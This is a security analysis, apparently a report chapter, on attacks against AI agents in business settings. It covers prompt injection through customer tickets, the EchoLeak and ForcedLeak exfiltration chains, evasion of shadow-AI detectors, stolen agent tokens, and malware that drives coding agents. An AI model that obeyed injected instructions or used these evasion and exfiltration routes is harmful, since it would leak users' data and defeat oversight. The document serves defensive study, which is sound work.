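Security vendors pay for much of the research on insiders. DTEX, which sells software for managing insider risk, sponsored the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026). The institute interviewed 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations and divided insider incidents by cause:

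| Cause | Share of incidents | Average cost of one incident | What the threat of a sanction can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent employee or contractor | 53% | $747,107 | Encourage care, at most |
| Malicious insider | 27% | $742,125 | Deter those who expect to be caught |
| Outsider with stolen credentials | 20% | $842,462 | Almost nothing |

So in nearly three-quarters of these incidents, nobody involved had weighed a gain against the risk of punishment by an employer. The malicious insiders may have done so, but it did not deter them. The survey can't show how common misuse is across companies, because every organisation in it had suffered at least one insider incident.

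Verizon, which also sells security services, publishes a study that draws on wider data from almost a hundred contributors, including incident-response firms, law enforcement and insurance brokers. Insiders were involved in 12% of more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, down from 18% a year earlier, and many of those cases were mistakes or shortcuts that backfired. System administrators, who can often change the log, made up 19% of the insiders.

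Deliberate misuse is rarer. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) puts privilege misuse, its category for the abuse of legitimate access, at 3% of breaches, down from 7% the year before. This is compatible with the Ponemon Institute's 27%, which is a share of insider incidents only. Intrusions from outside rose from 53% to 61% of breaches, which would have reduced the share of everything else, so the fall in privilege misuse does not show that deterrence succeeded.

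Another Ponemon survey, sponsored by the security company OPSWAT, found that 61% of organisations had suffered file-related breaches through insiders within two years, according to BetaNews' *Insider breaches hit 61 percent of enterprises*. That figure combines negligent and malicious insiders, so it is little help in judging deterrence. Cost estimates vary widely. Carrier Management quotes an IBM figure of $4.92 million for one malicious insider incident, more than six times the Ponemon Institute's. The two figures probably cover different events, since IBM's report is about data breaches and the institute includes any incident that damages core data, networks or systems.

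None of these studies can count misuse that nobody noticed. Ponemon (2026), in *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks*, writes that malicious insiders are harder to detect than outside attackers because they may have wider access to sensitive information. If he is right, the counts probably understate malicious incidents more than other kinds. The studies also can't count employees who considered misuse and decided against it, so they don't directly measure how well deterrence works.

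### Employees who lend agents their own credentials

Careless employees can weaken deterrence for everyone else by giving an agent their own login. Members of the OpenID Foundation report that private equity firms run AI assistants that sign in as partners to read email and documents about planned mergers. They also report that agents at some insurers decide claims while signed in as human adjusters. These reports show that the practice has reached sensitive work, but they are members' observations rather than survey results, so they don't show how common it is.

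Information about an unannounced merger is valuable, so the potential gain in the private equity case is large. If somebody leaks it, the log shows only that a partner's account opened the file. The partner may have read it, the agent may have fetched it for a legitimate task, or a colleague with access to the agent may have asked for it. The leaker knows that the log entry would be the same in each case.

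Identity teams told the foundation that they reuse existing keys because they get days, not months, to connect an agent to company systems. Its members have also seen tokens that last four months stored for agents to use. The foundation recommends tokens that expire within minutes for most agent tasks.

Its main recommendation is to give each agent its own credentials, with a cryptographic link to the person or organisation it acts for. This would make the log clearer and let a company shut down one agent without locking out its user. In Juncker's story, a short-lived token would have helped only if the service that renewed it had checked whether the employee still worked there.

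The foundation would also replace most approval clicks with rules that people set in advance, such as which resources an agent may open and when it must stop to ask. The authorization system would enforce those rules, so they would still apply when the user was tired or dishonest.

### Unapproved agents on company laptops

An employee may also run an agent without the company's knowledge. Verizon reports that 67% of users access AI services from company devices through non-corporate accounts. The share of employees who regularly use AI on those devices, with or without approval, rose from 15% to 45% in a year. Many of these people are only using a chatbot, but an agent on a laptop can also run commands with its user's privileges.

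A November 2026 study, *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested whether a company can find such agents. Its researchers built Agent Detector, an open-source Windows program meant to scan each laptop every hour. It combines clues such as which AI service a program contacts, whether the program also runs commands, and what is installed.

The test used 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads on one workstation, with five runs of each. The agents imitated the traces of real ones but made no real model calls. Three of the harmless workloads were "behavioural twins", which ran the same script as an agent but contacted an ordinary service, such as a software package index.

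Agent Detector found all 12 agents in most runs and flagged none of the harmless workloads. Two simpler rules, which checked only whether a program had an encrypted connection and ran commands, each flagged all three twins and a routine software installation. A company that disciplined people based on such a rule would accuse innocent developers.

The researchers caution that the result overstates how well their program works. They had corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results on the same test, and they scanned each agent seconds after it started, when its traces were fresh. Two of the 12 agents appeared in only three of five runs. The program identifies connections to some AI services from a temporary record of recent address lookups. In a separate test, it stopped identifying these connections within five minutes, even though the agents stayed connected.

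A single scan can also easily miss an agent that works in bursts. The researchers scanned one such agent 40 times at random intervals and detected it 15 times (37.5%). If each hourly scan independently had the same chance of detection, an agent that worked this way all day would escape all eight scans only about 2% of the time (0.625⁸ ≈ 0.023). Larkfield would therefore very probably notice a developer who openly used such an agent throughout the working day.

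Agent Detector would be much less likely to detect someone with a reason to hide. It missed an agent that ran for five seconds between scans, one inside a Linux virtual machine on the same laptop, and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay. The researchers did not design the program to catch deliberate evasion, because they do not think software on a laptop can defeat a determined user with administrator rights. People who mean no harm are therefore the most likely to be detected, which is the opposite of what deterrence requires.

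When the program finds an unapproved agent, it shows the user the company's AI policy and asks her to acknowledge it, but doesn't block the agent. The notice addresses a weakness of deterrence, which can't work on people who don't know the rule. TechTarget cites a survey by KnowBe4, a security training company, in which only 18.5% of employees were aware of their employer's AI policy.

An acknowledgement makes it harder to plead ignorance later, but the researchers warn that it doesn't prove anyone read the notice. Any program running under the user's account, including the agent, could create the same record.

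A more punitive response might backfire. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI against company policy and 61% avoided revealing when they had used it. If Larkfield threatened to dismiss anyone who ran an unapproved agent, some developers would stop, but others would probably hide their use better.

### Insiders at AI developers

This problem is more serious at companies that develop AI models, because their staff may have access to models more capable than any public one. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some staff can also use "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety filters and exist partly for testing.

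*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) considers what a malicious insider could do with such access. The insider might use a model to help develop a biological weapon or carry out a large cyberattack. They might also sabotage the company's research or steal the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A thief with the weights could remove any remaining safeguards and run the model elsewhere.

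Deterrence is weak protection against harm on this scale. The condition compares the sanction with the insider's gain and leaves out everyone else's losses. A threat of prison that deterred 999 out of 1,000 employees would be a great success at Larkfield, but at an AI developer the remaining employee might cause a catastrophe. Some insiders also act from ideology or for a foreign government, and may value success more than they fear any sanction an employer could impose.

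Delaney and colleagues accept strong deterrence as evidence that internal use is safe, along with thorough vetting and few employees flagged as a concern. But they add that even world-class personnel security cannot eliminate the risk, and that foreign agents are especially hard to catch. They also quote Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which the company acknowledges that defending against sophisticated insiders would take more investment in security than it had made.

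Their proposal is for developers to report regularly to regulators on the risks of internal use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to describe how they manage catastrophic risks of this kind, and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories to protect against insider threats. Because these rules leave developers much discretion over the details, Delaney and colleagues suggest a common structure, with evidence on an insider's means, motive and opportunity:

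- **Means:** how much more an internal model helps with weapons or cyberattacks than public models do, and whether it refuses harmful requests from authorised staff.
- **Motive:** how the company vets people for high-risk roles, which security violations have occurred, and how many people it has flagged.
- **Opportunity:** how many people have each level of access, including access to models with reduced safety filters, how the company logs their use, and which sensitive operations need more than one person's approval.

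Developers would report every three months, and within 14 days if a change seriously undermined their earlier case that internal use was safe. They would put the evidence on insiders in a confidential annex, because details of vetting and monitoring could help someone evade them. Confidentiality need not weaken deterrence, since a company can tell its staff that it logs every use of a model without explaining how it searches the logs. However, the public could not check the evidence. As Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, the value of the reports would depend on how well regulators could assess them.

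Besides recording names, the proposal limits access and requires a second person's approval. These controls can stop an insider who has no fear of being caught.

### The case for deterrence

Larkfield is not an AI developer, and its engineer could reasonably object that most of her colleagues would never sell a customer list, whatever the odds of being caught. Verizon's low figure for privilege misuse fits this view. The figure doesn't distinguish honest employees from those who are afraid of losing their jobs, but Larkfield benefits from both honesty and fear. Treating every employee as a likely thief would also slow down a lot of ordinary work to prevent a few cases of misuse.

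Agents can strengthen deterrence. An employee who uses the ticket agent to get the customer list has to ask for it in words, whereas copying files by hand leaves no statement of what she wanted. If the harness keeps an authenticated copy of her request, she will struggle to claim that the agent fetched the list by mistake. The copy would help less against someone who split the job into several innocent-looking questions.

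Reliable attribution is also useful after deterrence has failed. It helps Larkfield to discipline the right person, disable her account and find the other records she touched. Larkfield needs to do this quickly. In the Ponemon Institute's survey, organisations took 67 days on average to contain an incident, and contained only 13% of incidents within 30 days. Average costs were $14.2 million where containment took less than 30 days and $21.9 million where it took more than 90, although the difference may arise because worse incidents take longer to contain.

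On its page for the Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), the sponsor, DTEX, credits insider-risk programmes with avoiding seven incidents and saving $8.2 million. DTEX has an interest in that result, and companies that set up such programmes may differ from others in ways that also reduce incidents.

Better attribution can be enough to restore deterrence. Suppose Larkfield gives each agent its own cryptographic identity and records whom it acts for, which raises the chance of tracing misuse from 0.3 to 0.9. If the chance of noticing the harm stays at 0.5, the expected sanction for selling the customer list rises from $75,000 to $225,000, well above the $100,000 gain. The engineer could fairly call this a defence of premise 2, but she used that premise to argue that the message service did not need strong authentication, and here the premise holds only because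 Larkfield has added strong authentication.

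## Prompt injection and requests that are authentic but not intended

Under premise 4 of the restricted threat model, the people who write text inside the network have no hostile intent. Even if Larkfield's engineer is right that this is true of all her colleagues, she could still lose a clinic's data, because the ticket agent also reads what customers write.

### How a stranger's ticket becomes an employee's request

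Suppose Larkfield has abandoned the restricted model and now uses workload certificates, signed messages, token exchange and encryption on every connection. A stranger uses the public support form to submit a ticket in a clinic's name, reporting that the nightly calendar export is failing. Further down, what looks like an ordinary troubleshooting note includes an instruction to send the export to a new address. A support employee skims the first few lines and asks the ticket agent to fix the export.

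| Step | Check | Why the request passes |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger files the ticket | The form checks length and format | The ticket is ordinary text |
| The employee asks for a fix | Single sign-on and a signature on her message | She really did send the request |
| The harness fetches the ticket | A token for that ticket, and TLS | The agent may read it, and nobody altered it on the way |
| The model returns a tool call that asks for the new address | None | Nothing compares the call with what she asked for |
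| The harness requests a token for the deployment agent | The authorization server checks the employee's token and the ticket agent's identity | Both are genuine |
| The deployment agent receives the request | Mutual TLS and the new token | The ticket agent sent it, with a valid token |
| The production system changes the address | The final token and the deployment agent's permissions | The deployment agent may edit export settings |

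The production log now contains a valid delegation chain from the employee through both agents. The chain omits the stranger, who had no authority to delegate, and the log does not link a tool call to the sentence in the prompt that led to it, so the employee looks responsible.

Strong authentication can even make things worse for the employee. When anyone could write any name in a header, she could say that somebody had forged hers, but now the cryptography confirms that the request came from her session.

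Honest staff can also accidentally hide where the text came from. If a colleague copies the troubleshooting note into the wiki to help others, the wiki's history shows a trusted employee as the note's author. Premise 4 is true of everyone who can edit the wiki, but the wiki now contains an instruction written by a stranger.

### Why the model follows the ticket

Databases once had a similar weakness. A customer could type a command into a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers fixed this by sending their own command separately from the customer's input, so the database never runs the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the employee's request and the ticket as one sequence of text.

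The harness can put markers around the ticket to label it as untrusted, and developers can train the model to ignore instructions between them. But the markers only influence the model's output. Anthropic (2026) told NIST that an agent has no reliable way to tell legitimate tool output from instructions hidden in it. It added that each tool an agent can call gives attackers another place to put text, and that a task with many steps gives them several chances to attack.

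Security specialists call a program in the ticket agent's position a confused deputy. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, describing a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who could not overwrite the billing file directly asked the compiler to save some output under that file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

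The usual fix is for the deputy to use the requester's authority instead of its own. Hardy's compiler would then have failed to open the billing file, because the user had no right to write to it. Token exchange does something similar for Larkfield, since the production system can refuse anything the support employee isn't allowed to do. This limits the damage, but the agent is still a confused deputy, because the stranger's text arrives during a task the employee started and the agent uses her authority to act for him.

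A chain of agents makes the problem worse if each one uses its own credentials. Li and colleagues describe an agent with few privileges inducing a more privileged one to carry out a sensitive operation, bypassing access controls that would have applied if a single agent had done the whole task. At Larkfield, the ticket agent can't edit production settings itself, but it can ask the deployment agent to edit them.

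### EchoLeak and ForcedLeak

Researchers have demonstrated such attacks on two widely used business products. The original EchoLeak attack targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot and needed only one email from outside the company. Copilot answers employees' questions by retrieving relevant emails, files and chat messages and adding them to the prompt. Only employees can use it, so the equivalent of premise 1 was true.

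The security company Aim Labs disclosed the vulnerability. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* how the email got past Microsoft's defences. The email addressed its human recipient and never mentioned AI, so a filter for injected instructions missed it. It also covered many ordinary office topics, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it for many kinds of questions. Once it was in the prompt, the model put sensitive information into the web address of an image. Copilot normally removed outside links from its answers, but not links written in a less common format.

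The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the information out without a click. The browser accepted images only from a list of approved addresses, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch content from anywhere. The email also led Copilot to omit the email from its cited sources, so the employee had no obvious clue that it was responsible.

Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft finished its patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and said customers did not need to act. Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before the patch. Microsoft told Aim Labs that no customers had been affected, and a later case study, *EchoLeak* (2025), also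 records no use by real attackers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that such an attack can work against a major product, but not that such attacks are common.

ForcedLeak was a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent service, that an outsider could exploit through a public form much like Larkfield's. Companies use the form to collect enquiries from possible customers, and Salesforce stores these in the same system as the company's sales records. Noma, the security company that found the flaw, showed that text in an enquiry could make the agent look up other customers' details and send them out in the address of an image. That address pointed to an expired web domain that an outsider could take over. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Noma's explanation that the model could not distinguish legitimate data in its context from instructions it should accept only from trusted sources.

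Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted web addresses on 8 September, according to the timeline in Security Affairs' *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce told Infosecurity Magazine that its patches stop agents from sending output to untrusted addresses (*Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*). Salesforce also regained control of the expired domain. These changes block the route by which the data left, but the model could still follow instructions in the text of an enquiry. Noma's Alon Tron called the patches effective but said the fundamental problem remained, Dataconomy reported.

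Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak to what he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to hostile text, and a way to send data out. Salesforce's fix blocked one route for sending data out. Larkfield could do the same by allowing exports only to approved destinations, which would block the export to the stranger's new address.

### How often attacks succeed

Early measurements mainly showed that weak tests make defences look stronger than they are. In January 2025, NIST described tests of agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and new attacks written for that model succeeded 81% of the time. In October 2025, *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, reported breaking 12 published defences by adapting attacks to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences,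 although the original evaluations of most had reported rates near zero.

Models have improved a lot since then, but attack success rates still mean little without the number of attempts and whether the attacker could adapt. The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text is in something the agent reads. The benchmark replays attacks from a public competition, so they do not adapt to the model being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports results from it, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a larger set of attacks.

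| Reported by | Model | Fixed attacks in the set | At least one success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | 2.0% |
| Anthropic | Muse Spark | 1,130 | 16.5% |
| Anthropic | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | 20.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | 8.5% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | 27.0% |

This table doesn't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust as Astra, because GPT-5.6 Sol appears twice with different results and the safeguards differed. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. OpenAI tested a version of Astra with its safeguards on.

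Both system cards come from companies with models to sell. Gray Swan has since started an independent tracker, which it funds itself. In December 2026, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, the best result, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the worst. The rate for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64.7%, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The models with the worst results can be downloaded and run on a company's own hardware. If Larkfield ran one of them to keep its prompts away from an outside provider, its agent could be far easier to hijack.

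Tests with attackers who adapt are closer to what a determined outsider might do. Anthropic ran three on Opus 5, and the results here are for the model with extended reasoning switched on:

- **Coding:** an automated attacker, tuned on the same 40 scenarios against earlier models, made 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios, and in 4 when Anthropic added a filter that inspects tool results.
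- **Computer use:** an automated attacker tuned on the test's 14 scenarios made 200 attempts at each and succeeded in one, with or without the filter.
- **Web browsing:** professional testers' attacks had 10 attempts at each of 129 scenarios and succeeded in 11. With the filter and a second check on outgoing tool calls, they succeeded in none.

Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately generous to the attacker, who could practise on the test scenarios. A stranger filing tickets at Larkfield can't see the agent's instructions or tools, and someone may notice repeated attempts.

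### What a 1% success rate means after 300 attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p = 0.01, the probability that at least one of n = 300 attempts succeeds is P = 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95. An attacker can easily file many tickets, and a single hostile document can also reach the agent many times if many employees ask about it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes the 1% success rate that Anthropic reported for an earlier model as a meaningful risk.

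However, real attempts are not independent. A model that resists an attack on one task will often resist its variants on the same task too, so extra attempts gain less than the formula predicts. The published figures show how much less:

| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
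| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The first row uses Anthropic's figures, and the other two use those in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

This is less reassuring than it looks, because successes tend to cluster where the model is weak. In the computer-use test, roughly 15 of 2,800 attempts (about 0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The attacker's success rate was about 7.5% in that scenario and zero in the other 13. At 7.5%, an attacker needs only about 39 independent attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, whereas the average rate would suggest more than 550. Larkfield needs to know whether its own export task is like the weak scenario or the 13 strong ones, which it can't learn from an average.

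An attacker who learns from each failure also violates the independence assumption, but in the other direction, because later attempts are better than earlier ones.

The browsing test's result of zero successful attacks also has a margin of error. If an attacker could break 2.3% of such scenarios, a sample of 129 would still show no successes about 5% of the time. I would treat the result as strong evidence that the rate in that product is low, but not that it is zero.

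### Training and filters

Developers train models to resist prompt injection by attacking them and rewarding them for continuing with the user's task. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker. In OpenAI's own tests of hostile text in outside content, GPT-5.6 Sol resisted 96.23% of attacks and Astra resisted 99.79%.

Training a model on more attacks does not always make it more resistant. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained one copy of a small model on 7,132 successful attacks found by one automated tool, and another copy on 4,282 found by a second tool. They then tried three new attacks on 40 difficult tasks. The most effective one hijacked the copy trained on more attacks in 19 tasks and the other copy in 11. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated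 the same few tricks in different words.

They then built a system that rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Ordinary attacks on the retrained agents succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Kodathala used for aiAuthZ. An attacker allowed about 250 rewrites still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks. One model could still do ordinary work after the training, finishing 64.95% of its tasks when nobody was attacking, compared with 61.86% before.

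A filter is a separate program that looks for injected instructions before the main model reads the text. It can be easy to add, but it has to make the same difficult distinction as the model. EchoLeak's email got through because it read like a message to an employee. Filters can also stop useful work. PromptGuard, for example, discards any document it flags, including the parts the agent needs. In the same set of experiments, it blocked slightly more attacks of one kind than the retrained model did, but the agent using it finished only 16.19% of its users' tasks. If Larkfield used such a filter, a stranger could stop the agent from handling a clinic's tickets by adding suspicious text to them.

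The benefit also varies by model and setting. VentureBeat reports that an attacker given 200 attempts at Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, eventually succeeded 78.6% of the time in a graphical interface without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a restricted coding environment, the model resisted every attempt even without safeguards.

### Tracking where data came from

Another approach accepts that the model may follow hostile text and limits what can happen next. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues set out the best-known design, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, in 2025. It divides the work between two models and an interpreter, a program that carries out the steps of a plan. For the failed export, it would work like this:

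1. A privileged model sees the employee's request but not the ticket. It writes a short program, such as "read the ticket, extract the error message, look up the export's settings, propose a correction".
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it needs something from the ticket, it passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything computed from that value inherits the labels.
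4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels with the company's policy.

The privileged model wrote the program without seeing the stranger's text, so that text can't add a step to it. The quarantined model may well return the stranger's address, but the address would carry a label marking it as coming from a customer's ticket. Larkfield's policy could require export addresses to come from the clinic's account record, in which case the interpreter would refuse the change or refer it to a person. The label also corrects the trace, because the log could record that the address came from the ticket and not from the employee.

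In effect, CaMeL extends Hardy's cure. It asks whose data determined each part of a request, as well as whose authority the request uses.

An agent using CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps can be planned before the agent reads anything. A request like "Find out why the export fails and fix it" is harder, because the next step depends on what the ticket and the source code contain. Somebody also has to write the policies, and overly strict ones would lead employees to approve requests without checking them.

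Later work extends the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen, whose steps are much harder to plan in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, from 2026, has the trusted model write a complete plan, with branches for different situations, before it sees any screen. The best version kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without the defence. An attacker can still change what is on the screen so that the agent follows a branch that the plan permits but the user would not want. Microsoft's FIDES also labels data and enforces rules on how it may flow. PYMNTS describes it as a way to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically, using fixed rules instead of a model's judgement.

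### Meta's Rule of Two

Few companies could rebuild their agents around CaMeL this month, but most could apply the Rule of Two, which Meta published in October 2025. It says that an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes input that the company cannot trust.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

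An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as a person's approval. The rule resembles Willison's trifecta, which is about stolen data, but it also covers harmful changes.

Larkfield's ticket agent has all three, because it reads strangers' tickets, can open customer records and source code, and can send requests to the deployment agent. The company could remove the third by having the agent write a diagnosis for the employee instead of contacting the deployment agent, though this would lose some speed. For tasks that don't involve tickets, the agent could keep its access and its ability to request changes.

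The rule is attractive because a company can apply it without knowing how often its model resists attacks. But every internal agent that reads email or customer records probably handles some untrusted text, so applying the rule strictly would put many useful agents under supervision. Starting a new session doesn't help if the agent keeps its old notes, which may include untrusted text. Even an agent with only two of the properties, such as one that reads tickets and customer records but can't change anything, can mislead an employee with a false diagnosis.

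### Approval at the affected system

An employee's approval can stop the stranger's request if she sees what will change. If the ticket agent asks "May I apply the fix for the failed export?", she will probably agree. But the model wrote that question after reading the hostile text, so it may not mention the address change. The production system should instead generate its own request, showing the clinic's name with the old and new addresses. It should also hold the change until someone approves it through a channel that the agents can't use.

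TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every tool call against the authenticated user's authorization, and that people approve payments, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. The authorization check alone would not have stopped the stranger if support employees are allowed to change export addresses, but requiring approval would have given someone a chance to do so.

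Instructions to the model are a weaker form of approval. OpenAI gives its agents a confirmation policy that sets out when to stop and ask the user. In tests with ambiguous tasks and complicated permissions, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. Astra's rate fell only from 6.8% to 4.3%, and its rate of data leaks did not improve. These tests did not specifically measure resistance to prompt injection. The policy is still useful, but it is text in the same prompt as the ticket, so a model that follows the ticket may ignore the policy.

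Approval takes staff time, and Anthropic argues that much of an agent's benefit disappears if a person has to approve every action. Larkfield can save time by requiring approval only for carefully chosen actions. If the deployment agent makes 200 changes a month and only six send data to a new destination, staff could review those six and let the others through. A fixed rule, such as aiAuthZ's list of known payees, takes even less staff time but blocks some legitimate new requests.

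### Whether a complete fix is possible

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one databases have, because models do not separate instructions from data. It advised companies to treat a model as a deputy that attackers can always confuse, and to limit the resulting harm. OpenAI conceded the same month that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. The headline refers to Anthropic's result in the browsing test, where no attacks succeeded. That result depended on additional checks around the model, without which attackers broke 11 of the 129 scenarios.

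These doubts are compatible with the provable security claimed for CaMeL. The National Cyber Security Centre and OpenAI doubt that anyone can make a model ignore every hostile instruction, whereas CaMeL's guarantee concerns which tool calls can follow when the model does not ignore one. The guarantee covers only calls that pass through the interpreter, and it holds only if the policy is correct and the labels are accurate. If an employee has copied the stranger's note into the wiki and the policy trusts the wiki, CaMeL will accept the address.

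No policy on tool calls can ensure that what the agent tells people is true. Suppose the ticket agent can't contact the deployment agent, but tells the employee that the clinic has moved its server and needs a new export address. She believes it and makes the change herself. Her request is authentic and intended, but she made it because of what the stranger wrote.

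## Compromised agents, stolen credentials and poisoned tools

An agent is compromised when an attacker controls all or part of its process, credentials, tools or stored memory. Such an attacker may not need the model at all, whereas the stranger who filed the hostile ticket needed it to follow his instructions. Premise 3 of the restricted threat model, that an agent acts for the person whose name it bears, can then fail even if nobody forges a name.

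Suppose Larkfield still has the workload certificates and signed tokens that replaced its self-written names. What they prove depends on which part the attacker controls:

| The attacker controls | Identity still proves | Identity no longer proves |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent's bearer token | The issuer gave this token to the ticket agent | That the ticket agent sent the request |
| Software on the agent's host | The request used a key or token held on that host | That the agent's own program made the request |
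| A tool or software package | The approved agent called the tool | That the tool did only what the agent asked, or returned honest results |
| The agent's stored memory | The unaltered agent sent the request in a genuine session | That the request follows from what the employee asked for |

### Tokens stolen from Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a sales software company. Customers use OAuth tokens to connect Drift to their own systems, such as Salesforce. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that, between 8 and 18 August 2025, an attacker used stolen Drift tokens to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts. Google, which investigated the theft, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected.

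The tokens were genuine, so the attacker did not need a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Larsen and colleagues think the main aim was to find more credentials. After exporting the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, Amazon cloud keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, searched the data taken from it and found 104 of its API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all. Larkfield has the same exposure if clinics paste passwords into their tickets, because an attacker with a token that can only read tickets could use those passwords to get into other systems.

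The attacker deleted the query jobs, but the logs survived, so companies could still investigate what data had been taken. They had to look for unusual activity under the name of the Drift connection, such as requests from unfamiliar network addresses. This traceable identity let them see which integration to shut down, but not who had used it.

According to Salesloft's account, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, the attacker got into the company's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then reached Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the customers' tokens there. The affected companies therefore could not have prevented the theft by checking their own employees' logins more strictly.

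Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known use. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google then advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as potentially compromised. Salesloft had at first indicated that customers who did not connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected, so a company that relied on that statement might have left stolen tokens active.

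### The Nx packages and the coding agents

In the same month, another attacker poisoned Nx, a software build tool distributed through npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025), traces the attack to an automated check that ran whenever someone proposed a change to the code. A flaw in the check let text in the proposal's title run as a command. The maintainers removed the check from the main branch within a day, but it remained in older branches, and the attacker used one of these to obtain the token for publishing new versions of Nx.

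The malicious versions of the main package began to appear at 6:32 pm on 26 August and remained available for about four hours. The first public warning came after two hours, but nobody on the team noticed it for almost another 90 minutes. Installing one of these versions ran a script that searched the computer for credentials and posted them in a new repository under the victim's GitHub account. Because the token was valid, GitHub recorded the activity under the victim's name, and victims appeared to have published their own secrets.

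The malware also tried to use any coding agent it found on the machine (Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q) to list files that might be worth stealing. Two security companies analysed the leaked data. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* draws on more than a thousand cases, and GitGuardian (2025) draws on 1,079 repositories that contained at least one secret.

| Measure | Wiz | GitGuardian |
|---|---|---|
| Victims with an AI tool installed | About 50% | 33% |
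| Attempts to use the AI tool that worked | Under a quarter sent out data | 95 of 366 (26%) wrote the requested list |
| Private repositories later made public | Over 6,700 | 10,767 |

The coding agents added little to the theft. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets among the 20,000 files that leaked with the agents' help. Most of the more than 2,000 leaked secrets came from the malware's ordinary code, which looked for credentials in known places. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Almost a quarter of the attempts on Gemini failed because its default settings kept it inside the working directory, and others failed because of problems such as missing credit. These tools dated from August 2025, and newer ones may be better at both refusing and finding files. I would rely more on the directory limit than on refusals for protection, because the refusals varied between runs.

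A coding agent on a laptop has no good way to tell a developer's request from one made by malware running under her account. Any log the agent keeps will attribute both to her.

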